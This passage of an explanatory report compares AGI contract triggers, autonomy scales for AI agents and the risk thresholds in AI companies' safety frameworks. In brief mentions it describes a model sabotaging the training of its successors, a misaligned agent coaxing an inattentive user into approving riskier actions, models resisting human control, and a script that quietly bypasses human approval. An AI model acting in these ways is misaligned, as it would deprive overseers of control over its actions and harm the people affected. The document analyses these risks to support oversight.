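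The clause is quite sensible commercially, because it lets an investor keep its special rights until the business can pay what it promised. But it is a strange way to define AGI, because the threshold depended on the return Microsoft had negotiated. If Microsoft had accepted half the return, OpenAI would have needed only half the earning power to meet the definition.

According to sources cited by Futurism, OpenAI's executives also discussed declaring AGI when the company released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This would be hard to defend under the charter, since programming is one occupation and far from being most economically valuable work. It's not known how seriously they considered it.

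The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that the contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI until 2030. Microsoft therefore had an interest in a strict definition of AGI. Under a lenient one, it could lose rights if OpenAI's systems qualified and breach the contract if its own did.

### October 2025: an independent panel

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft had the right to block the change. OpenAI had leverage too, because it alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025).

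The agreement that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October settled both matters. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several rights depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
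- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would run through 2032 and cover systems built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This removed the central restriction of the 2019 arrangement, which had barred Microsoft from using an AGI commercially. Reaching AGI now mainly determined how long Microsoft would keep its exclusivity and receive payments.

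Those payments still gave OpenAI a strong incentive to reach the level. If it had $50 billion of revenue in a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion at the 20% share reported by Fortune (2026), so verification a year earlier would save it about that much. Microsoft would lose the $10 billion, but its stake in OpenAI might gain roughly $2.7 billion if OpenAI's value rose by the amount saved, which would reduce the conflict between the companies without removing it.

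The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI. The published terms had it verify OpenAI's declarations but gave it no power to make its own, so it could not act if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. OpenAI might have preferred to withhold a declaration if it expected one to alarm the public or attract regulators, although doing so would have been expensive because of the revenue payments.

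The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had suggested that the real test would be world GDP growing by 10% a year. This impact-based standard is very demanding, so using it would also have kept payments to Microsoft going for a long time.

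The same agreement gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. This approach is more practical because engineers can measure computing power without agreeing on what intelligence means, though computing power is only a proxy for how advanced a model is.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the deals, including one with Amazon, left the terms of their partnership unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it remained the same. The companies still did not reveal the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the profit test had survived.

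### April 2026: dates replace the level

Two months later the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms on its own blog.

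The April announcement did not mention AGI. Willison concluded from its wording about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and Fortune reported that the companies had removed the provision under which AGI would halt payments. Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to research methods when AGI was verified or in 2030, and the April announcement did not state whether that still applied.

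Microsoft lost its exclusivity but could count on revenue payments until 2030, subject to the cap. OpenAI could no longer end those payments early, but it gained a limit on what it would owe and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. The new terms also removed the financial reward for calling a system AGI, so no revenue payment to Microsoft depended on whether statements about an "AGI era" in September 2026 were true.

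The public principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 also put less emphasis on AGI than its charter had, and more on AI's economic and social effects, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*.

### AGI as a contract trigger

AGI was hard to use as a trigger because the companies wanted opposite answers about whether it had been reached and had no public test to settle the matter. A more detailed capability scale would have helped only partly. If the contract had used DeepMind's levels, the choice between requiring a majority of tasks and requiring 90% of them could have been worth billions of dollars, and the legal dispute would have shifted to that choice. A fixed set of tasks, a pass mark agreed in advance and testers whom neither company could replace would have left less to argue about, but would also have committed both companies to a view of AGI that might look foolish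 a few years later.

Dates avoid these problems, and they suit payments because an investor mainly wants to know how much money will arrive and when. But they serve the clause's original purpose poorly. If the worry is that a very powerful system might fall under commercial control, a licence that expires in 2032 provides no protection against a system built in 2028. The companies had already given up most of that protection in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI. Anyone who wants that protection still needs a trigger tied to what the system can do or to the harm it could cause.

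This one contract is too little evidence to rule out levels as triggers. The companies dropped the clause during a wider renegotiation over cloud services and exclusivity, and it is unclear from the published terms how much the difficulty of defining AGI contributed. Much of the wording remains secret. The companies could also change their trigger by mutual agreement, which a company cannot do with a threshold set by law. A narrower level, such as the ability to carry out a specified kind of cyberattack, would be easier to test than AGI.

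OpenAI did not publicly declare under the clause that it had reached AGI before the amendment, so the panel's method was never publicly tested. Musk's lawsuit did not test it either, and the trial largely avoided the question of what AGI means. His lawyers argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and AGI was central to the mission they accused it of abandoning. But The Information reported that the judge told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

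## Levels of autonomy and the division of responsibility

OpenAI's "Agents" level does not specify how closely people supervise the software. Responsibility-based scales start from that question, and several are modeled on the car industry's levels of driving automation.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

Engineers ranked machines by how much they did without people long before self-driving cars existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such rankings back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known scale today comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body that first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014. The table paraphrases the new short descriptions of the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*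 (2026) and takes the levels' names from the 2021 edition.

| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and intervenes when needed |
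| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives under defined conditions | Takes over after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High automation | Drives under defined conditions | Need not step in to reduce risk |
| 5 | Full automation | Drives in all conditions in which people can | Need not drive |

In SAE International's 2018 edition, the driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The levels show who does which parts of this task, but not how well they do it.

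The SAE levels don't measure how well a vehicle drives. A shuttle that follows one route around a company campus can be at Level 4, even if it would drive badly on a motorway, while a car that steers itself very well at motorway speed is at Level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, however many crashes it prevents, because it intervenes only for a moment. Even the trade press can blur this point, as when Butcher (2021), in *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*, calls the SAE document the industry's reference for "driving automation capabilities".

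SAE International assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, so the level can change several times during one trip.

### From Level 2 to Level 3

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The feature keeps the car in its lane and at a suitable distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. A Level 3 feature can handle the same traffic jam, and the car's movements may look identical from outside, but the person in the driving seat no longer has to watch the road.

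*Level of Driving Automation*, a table of duties from the law firm Simmons Wavelength, gives the driver the job of deciding when it is appropriate to switch on a Level 3 system and then being its "fallback-ready user". Fallback means driving the car or bringing it to a safe state after a failure, or when the car leaves the conditions the system can handle. SAE International treats this as a separate ability from driving, so a system that can handle a traffic jam may still need a person when a sensor fails. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves if there is an empty hard shoulder but otherwise need help. A Level 4 system no longer relies on a person for fallback.

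A level describes the role the designers intended for the person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control "still has the role of driver". This is a sensible way to decide who was responsible for watching the road, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone did so.

Product names can make the division of responsibility harder to understand. TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that legislators forced Tesla to rename the "misleading" technology there. A driver who takes such a name literally may look away while the car still needs human supervision.

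### Who answers for a crash

SAE International's levels don't assign liability. SAE International (2021) calls the document that defines them "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and it adds in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard. Lawmakers can use the levels to decide which systems a rule covers, but they have to write the rule themselves.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates autonomous from non-autonomous travel close to the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, though it does not use SAE's numbers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 feature fails this test because the driver has to monitor the road. If the government authorises a feature that passes but may need to hand back control, the person in the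 driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. A user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but must take over in time when the vehicle signals them to, and keeps other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. It generally requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, possibly the manufacturer. After one crash, the prosecutor, the regulator and the victim may each have to deal with a different party. Knowing that the car was at Level 3 helps the prosecutor identify the right party but doesn't settle the matter for the regulator or the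 victim.

China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that China's industry ministry had announced a mandatory national safety standard in August. It is the country's first such standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). So these rules, too, start where the system takes over the whole driving task.

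### DeepMind's six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues published a scale of autonomy alongside their matrix of performance and generality. The table below lists the AGI levels at which they think each kind of use is likely to work, and some of the risks they expect from it.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely to need | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI | No new ones |
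| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantial role when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI |
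| 4: Expert | AI leads, with human guidance | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Running a person's affairs as an assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

In 2023, Morris and colleagues described Level 5 as "not yet unlocked". Unlocking a level doesn't oblige anyone to use it. They illustrate this with cars. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, some people would still need ordinary ones, including learners, the examiners who test them, enthusiasts who enjoy driving, and anyone caught in weather that blocks the sensors.

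Morris and colleagues think that, to work well, Levels 3 to 5 may require a system to be good at metacognitive tasks, such as recognising when to ask for help, as well as generally competent. Their fully autonomous agent acts without constant oversight but consults people when necessary. A system that wrote excellent code but never detected ambiguity in its instructions would be a poor choice for that role.

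### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. To show how, they describe an imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy, keeping its model, its tools and the computer it works on the same. At each level, the user asks for help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

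| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits its work or takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses it and requests changes |
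| 4 | Approver | Chooses the data and asks only for passwords or sign-off | Approves or rejects particular actions |
| 5 | Observer | Researches and writes the whole report | Reads the logs or switches it off |

Feng and colleagues' labels are easy to confuse with DeepMind's because both scales use "consultant". At Level 2 of DeepMind's table, the AI is the consultant, and a person decides when to ask for its advice. At Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, and the agent asks for advice. The top levels also differ, since DeepMind's agent can still ask a question, whereas Feng and colleagues' Level 5 agent has no way to accept an answer.

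Feng and colleagues also object to frameworks that reserve autonomy for the most capable systems. A weak agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task, and a very capable one may be most useful as an assistant to someone learning a skill. Their disagreement with Morris and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because DeepMind's table describes when autonomous use is likely to succeed, and a developer can still give an agent more freedom than it can handle.

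The definition of "user" is a bigger problem for assigning responsibility. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the original request, which can be another AI system. An agent could therefore be at Level 1, closely directed by its operator, with no human involved. An investigator who knew the agent's level would still not know which person to ask about a mistake.

### Autonomy certificates

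Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body (a government agency, non-profit or company) could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to apply for renewal if the agent's tools or working environment changed, because such changes could alter its behaviour.

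Certificates could help developers combine agents made by different companies. A team of only Level 1 agents would get nothing done, because every agent would be waiting for instructions. A team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

Certifiers would need a way to measure autonomy, and Feng and colleagues propose a test with a user on standby. The agent first works alone, and it counts as Level 5 if its score reaches a chosen threshold, *T*. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4. If that isn't enough, the user gives advice, as at Level 3, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent succeeds.

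This test measures competence as well as design. If an agent scores 85% alone and 95% with a user approving its actions, it is at Level 5 when *T* is 80% and at Level 4 when *T* is 90%, though its design hasn't changed. A bad agent that never asks for help would get no level, because it would fail alone and couldn't accept assistance in the later rounds. Its developer could still release it to work unsupervised.

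*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels to help companies classify agents they have built for their own use, on the principle that more autonomous agents need more rigorous controls. Autonomy needs to be considered alongside "agency", which Feng and colleagues define as the capacity to form and carry out intentions. They describe an agent that does calculations all day without supervision and has no other tools, so it has a lot of autonomy but little agency. If controls depended on autonomy alone, they would be stricter for this agent than for one that could empty a company's bank account once a person approved the action.

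### Profiles with four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid that result by rating autonomy separately from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts SAE's levels to all kinds of agents. At Level 1 a system can do one task automatically, and at Level 2 it can do several while its principal stays ready to take over. At Level 3 it does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions, and at Level 4 it needs no help under certain conditions.

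Goal complexity describes how complex an objective an agent can pursue. Turning off a light, for example, is simpler than setting national interest rates. A Level 1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, while a Level 2 agent pursues its goal through a more complicated series of actions. A Level 3 agent can break a goal into parts, and a Level 4 agent can balance and order many parts that may themselves be difficult. A Level 5 agent can also generate its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the complexity an agent can handle could be roughly measured by comparing the number of steps it can reliably carry out with the number people typically need for similar tasks.

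They rate four systems on all the scales. The two language models are now several generations old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude can operate a computer. A regulator who looked only at autonomy ratings would treat them alike.

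An agent's level of autonomy helps an overseer decide how closely to supervise it, from an occasional review at Level 1 to continuous monitoring with an override at Level 4. Its efficacy determines how much protection other people need from its actions. As its goals become more complex, it gets harder to check whether the agent did what its principal wanted. An evaluator can compare a summary with one a person wrote, but a long plan with many trade-offs may have no obvious correct version. The agent's generality affects whether rules for one industry will be enough.

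The autonomy ratings still depend partly on competence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at Level 2 partly because people need to check its answers for mistakes. But the software doesn't require this check, so a user might skip it, and a developer could connect the same model to a system that emailed its answers to customers before anyone had reviewed them.

A profile therefore describes a particular deployment of a model. Adding tools, memory or a new setting can change several ratings at once, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent becomes a different agent. They recommend regular reassessment. They also think full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are significantly limited and its goals are reliably aligned with people's.

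### One model, three deployments

Suppose a mail-order shop receives 1,000 refund complaints a month and uses an AI model that recommends the right decision in 96% of them. The shop could use it in any of these ways:

- As a drafting aid. An employee reads each complaint, decides whether to pay and uses the model to draft the reply.
- As an agent that needs approval. The model reads the complaint, decides, and prepares the payment and the email. Nothing happens until an employee clicks "approve".
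- As an unattended agent. The model settles every complaint overnight, and a manager can read the log or switch it off.

The model's position in DeepMind's matrix of performance and generality is the same throughout, but its approximate autonomy levels, going by the wording of each scale, vary.

| Deployment | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Who might answer to the shop for a wrong refusal |
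|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting aid | 1 | 2 | 1 | The employee who decided |
| Approval needed | 4 | 4 | 3 | The employee who approved it, or the manager who set the workload |
| Unattended | 5 | 5 | 5 | The manager who chose this setting, or the agent's supplier |

The shop presumably owes the customer a refund in all three cases, so the customer may not care how the agent was deployed. The deployment matters more when the shop decides whom to discipline or whether to claim against its supplier. The supplier's position is weaker if it sold the agent as fit to run unattended, and stronger if its contract required human approval and the shop turned that requirement off.

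Turning off the approval requirement might take a minute. An employee could even bypass it unofficially with a small script that clicks "approve" every time. The agent would still request approval as its certificate described, so a certifier who examined only the agent would find nothing wrong. Determining the agent's level of autonomy in practice requires looking at how the shop uses it.

### When approval is only nominal

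An approval step can also fail without a script. If it takes five minutes to read a complaint and look up the order, checking 1,000 complaints a month takes about 83 hours. An employee who spends 20 seconds on each finishes in under six hours. The shop saves most of the labour it would save by running the agent unattended, and an employee's name is still on every decision.

The model gets 40 complaints wrong each month. Suppose an employee who reads everything catches 36 of these errors, while one who spends 20 seconds on each complaint catches 10. Then 4 wrong decisions reach customers with the drafting aid, 30 with hurried approval and 40 with no approval. In the number of mistakes that reach customers, hurried approval is much closer to the unattended agent than to the drafting aid.

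Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "rubber stamping" but leave open how to prevent it. They add that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also point out a problem with safety tests that check only whether an agent can finish a task alone. An agent that can make money by itself fits the usual description of a dangerous autonomous system better than one that needs a single click of approval, but the two pose similar risks.

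Users may not know what their role is. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go. A designer may have intended these people to be collaborators or approvers, but they understood too little to do either job well.

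SAE's rule that a negligent driver is still the driver would make the hurried employee responsible as the approver. That seems fair if the employee had time to check and chose not to, but much less fair if the shop allowed only 20 seconds for the check. If the employee were still held responsible in that case, a company could use the approval step to shift blame to its most junior staff. An auditor could test whether the employee was really checking by planting known errors among the complaints and counting how many the employee rejected.

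### Responsibility for an act and its effect on society

Who controls an agent is a poor measure of how much it changes society. Morris and colleagues list mass job losses as a risk of autonomy Level 4, where AI leads the work, but such losses could also happen at lower levels. Suppose a drafting aid lets one employee handle twice as many complaints, and every shop in the country adopts it. If the number of complaints stays the same, half of those jobs could disappear while a person still makes every decision. An unattended agent in one small shop would have a higher autonomy level but might replace nobody.

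Efficacy comes closer to measuring such effects, but it doesn't account for the number of users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale combines an agent's degree of control with the type of environment. A chatbot that influences the world only through the people who read its answers therefore gets the same rating whether it has ten readers or a hundred million. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect efficacy to rise dramatically when companies build agents into services with hundreds of millions of users. They acknowledge that the scale needs refinement and suggest speed, reversibility and scale of impact as possible additions.

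## Risk thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Levels of autonomy are little help against misuse. When a person uses a chatbot to help plan an attack, the person directs every step, so the system's autonomy is low even though the danger may be great. The leading AI companies address misuse through risk thresholds in their published safety frameworks. They wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to publish one.

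### From a harm to a safeguard

To set a risk threshold, a company starts with a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and works out which capability would make that harm much more likely. It then tests its models for that capability and, depending on the results, applies safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model.

A company has to judge the impact a capability could have before it knows what to test. A model might be superhuman at both chess and finding software flaws, but only its skill with software needs a threshold, because that skill could help someone shut down a hospital. This judgement can change even if the model doesn't. If governments became much better at containing outbreaks, the same help with biology would put fewer lives at risk, and a company might reasonably raise its threshold.

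A threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world. Tests use questions or exercises to measure this only indirectly, and their results are often unclear. If evaluators see a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that acts only on proof will do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule the capability out will add safeguards. Anthropic moved towards the more cautious rule in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In a September update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described early-warning tests and safeguards that it applies before a model reaches a threshold.

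The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Levels | Four separate thresholds with no common numbering | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
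| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Main duty | Maintain planned safeguards and publish an analysis of the risks | Have safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Assess and reduce the risk, more strictly at Critical levels |
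| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

### Anthropic's thresholds and the end of numbered levels

Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive systems, if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training and testing of its successors. The threshold depends partly on how a model is used, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

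The remaining threshold concerns automated research and development (R&D), which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would instead gain the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

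Until February 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had to apply a stricter level when a model passed a capability threshold. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

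Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise and the numbered levels for future models. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as a name for the safeguards on existing models, which it first activated in May 2025. For more capable models, it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Some models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which weakened the case for action by governments and other companies. US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

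Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The argument may be right, but every developer can use it to keep going. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if several rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

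Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions about risk. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Both must approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

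OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capabilities, which could open unprecedented ones. For self-improvement, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, explains that a High rating requires security controls in all three domains. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A Critical rating requires adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

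OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had four risk levels and included persuasion as a risk domain. The 2025 version kept only the top two levels and moved persuasion to other policies. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's later rewrite of its own framework addresses the same competitive problem.

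In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached the Critical threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

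Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework for such documents. Like Anthropic, it was moving from lists of safeguards towards arguments about risk. Arguments can adapt to new models more easily than lists can, but they make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has met its own standard.

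### Google DeepMind's earlier warning level

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 update to its safety framework added a level for harmful manipulation, the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind also extended the framework to misaligned models that might resist human control, and to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research.

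In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded groups that don't work for a state. With only a Critical level, a model just below the threshold could get much weaker protection than one just above it, even though tests might not reliably distinguish the two. An earlier level reduces that difference but requires defining a second threshold.

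### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ mainly in whom the AI could help and what expertise it could replace.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the AI does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist throughout the work |
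| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic's plan | Maintain ASL-3 protections or better | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Its recommendation for the industry | Stop individuals and small teams from gaining dangerous help | Stop even well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |

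The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and it exempts some trusted users because a vaccine researcher, for example, may have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plan is weaker than its recommendation for the industry, so a model could cross the higher threshold without obliging the company to provide all the protection it believes the risk calls for.

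In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

These decisions rest on indirect evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic said that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but it called the results ambiguous. Treating Opus 5.5 as over the lower threshold is consistent with this uncertainty, because a precautionary rule does not require proof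 that the model would help an attacker succeed.

Evidence about the higher threshold is even less direct. Nobody can responsibly test it by asking a team to develop a new weapon, so evaluators have to combine results on safer tasks with expert judgement about how much of a specialist's work a model could do. Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition in May 2026, less than six months before the decision on Mythos 5.2, to better match the threat it was worried about.

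### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports an experiment on whether a model's knowledge of biology helps novices in practice. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, which attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory. One group of 77 could use large language models, and the other 76 had to rely on the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group a participant was in.

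| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The difference in completing the core set, the trial's main measure, was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, but none of these differences was significant either. If AI had no effect on how well participants grew cells, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

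In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People in the AI group also probably got further through the intermediate steps. The trial therefore suggests, but does not establish, a modest benefit.

The results don't establish that AI was useless, either, because only nine people completed the core set. A standard calculation from those nine successes gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's, so AI could plausibly have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it.

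Almost everyone who used language models in the trial failed to complete the practical work, even though the models already scored highly on written biology tests. A model may be able to give the right answer, but a novice may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. A company that inferred real-world danger directly from test scores would have overestimated how much these models helped these novices.

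A laboratory trial does not directly measure harm, because an attacker would also need intent, materials and the ability to avoid detection, none of which the trial tested. However, Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with some technical training, who might benefit more from a model than the novices in this trial did. The higher threshold concerns well-funded teams, and a study of novices provides very little evidence about them.

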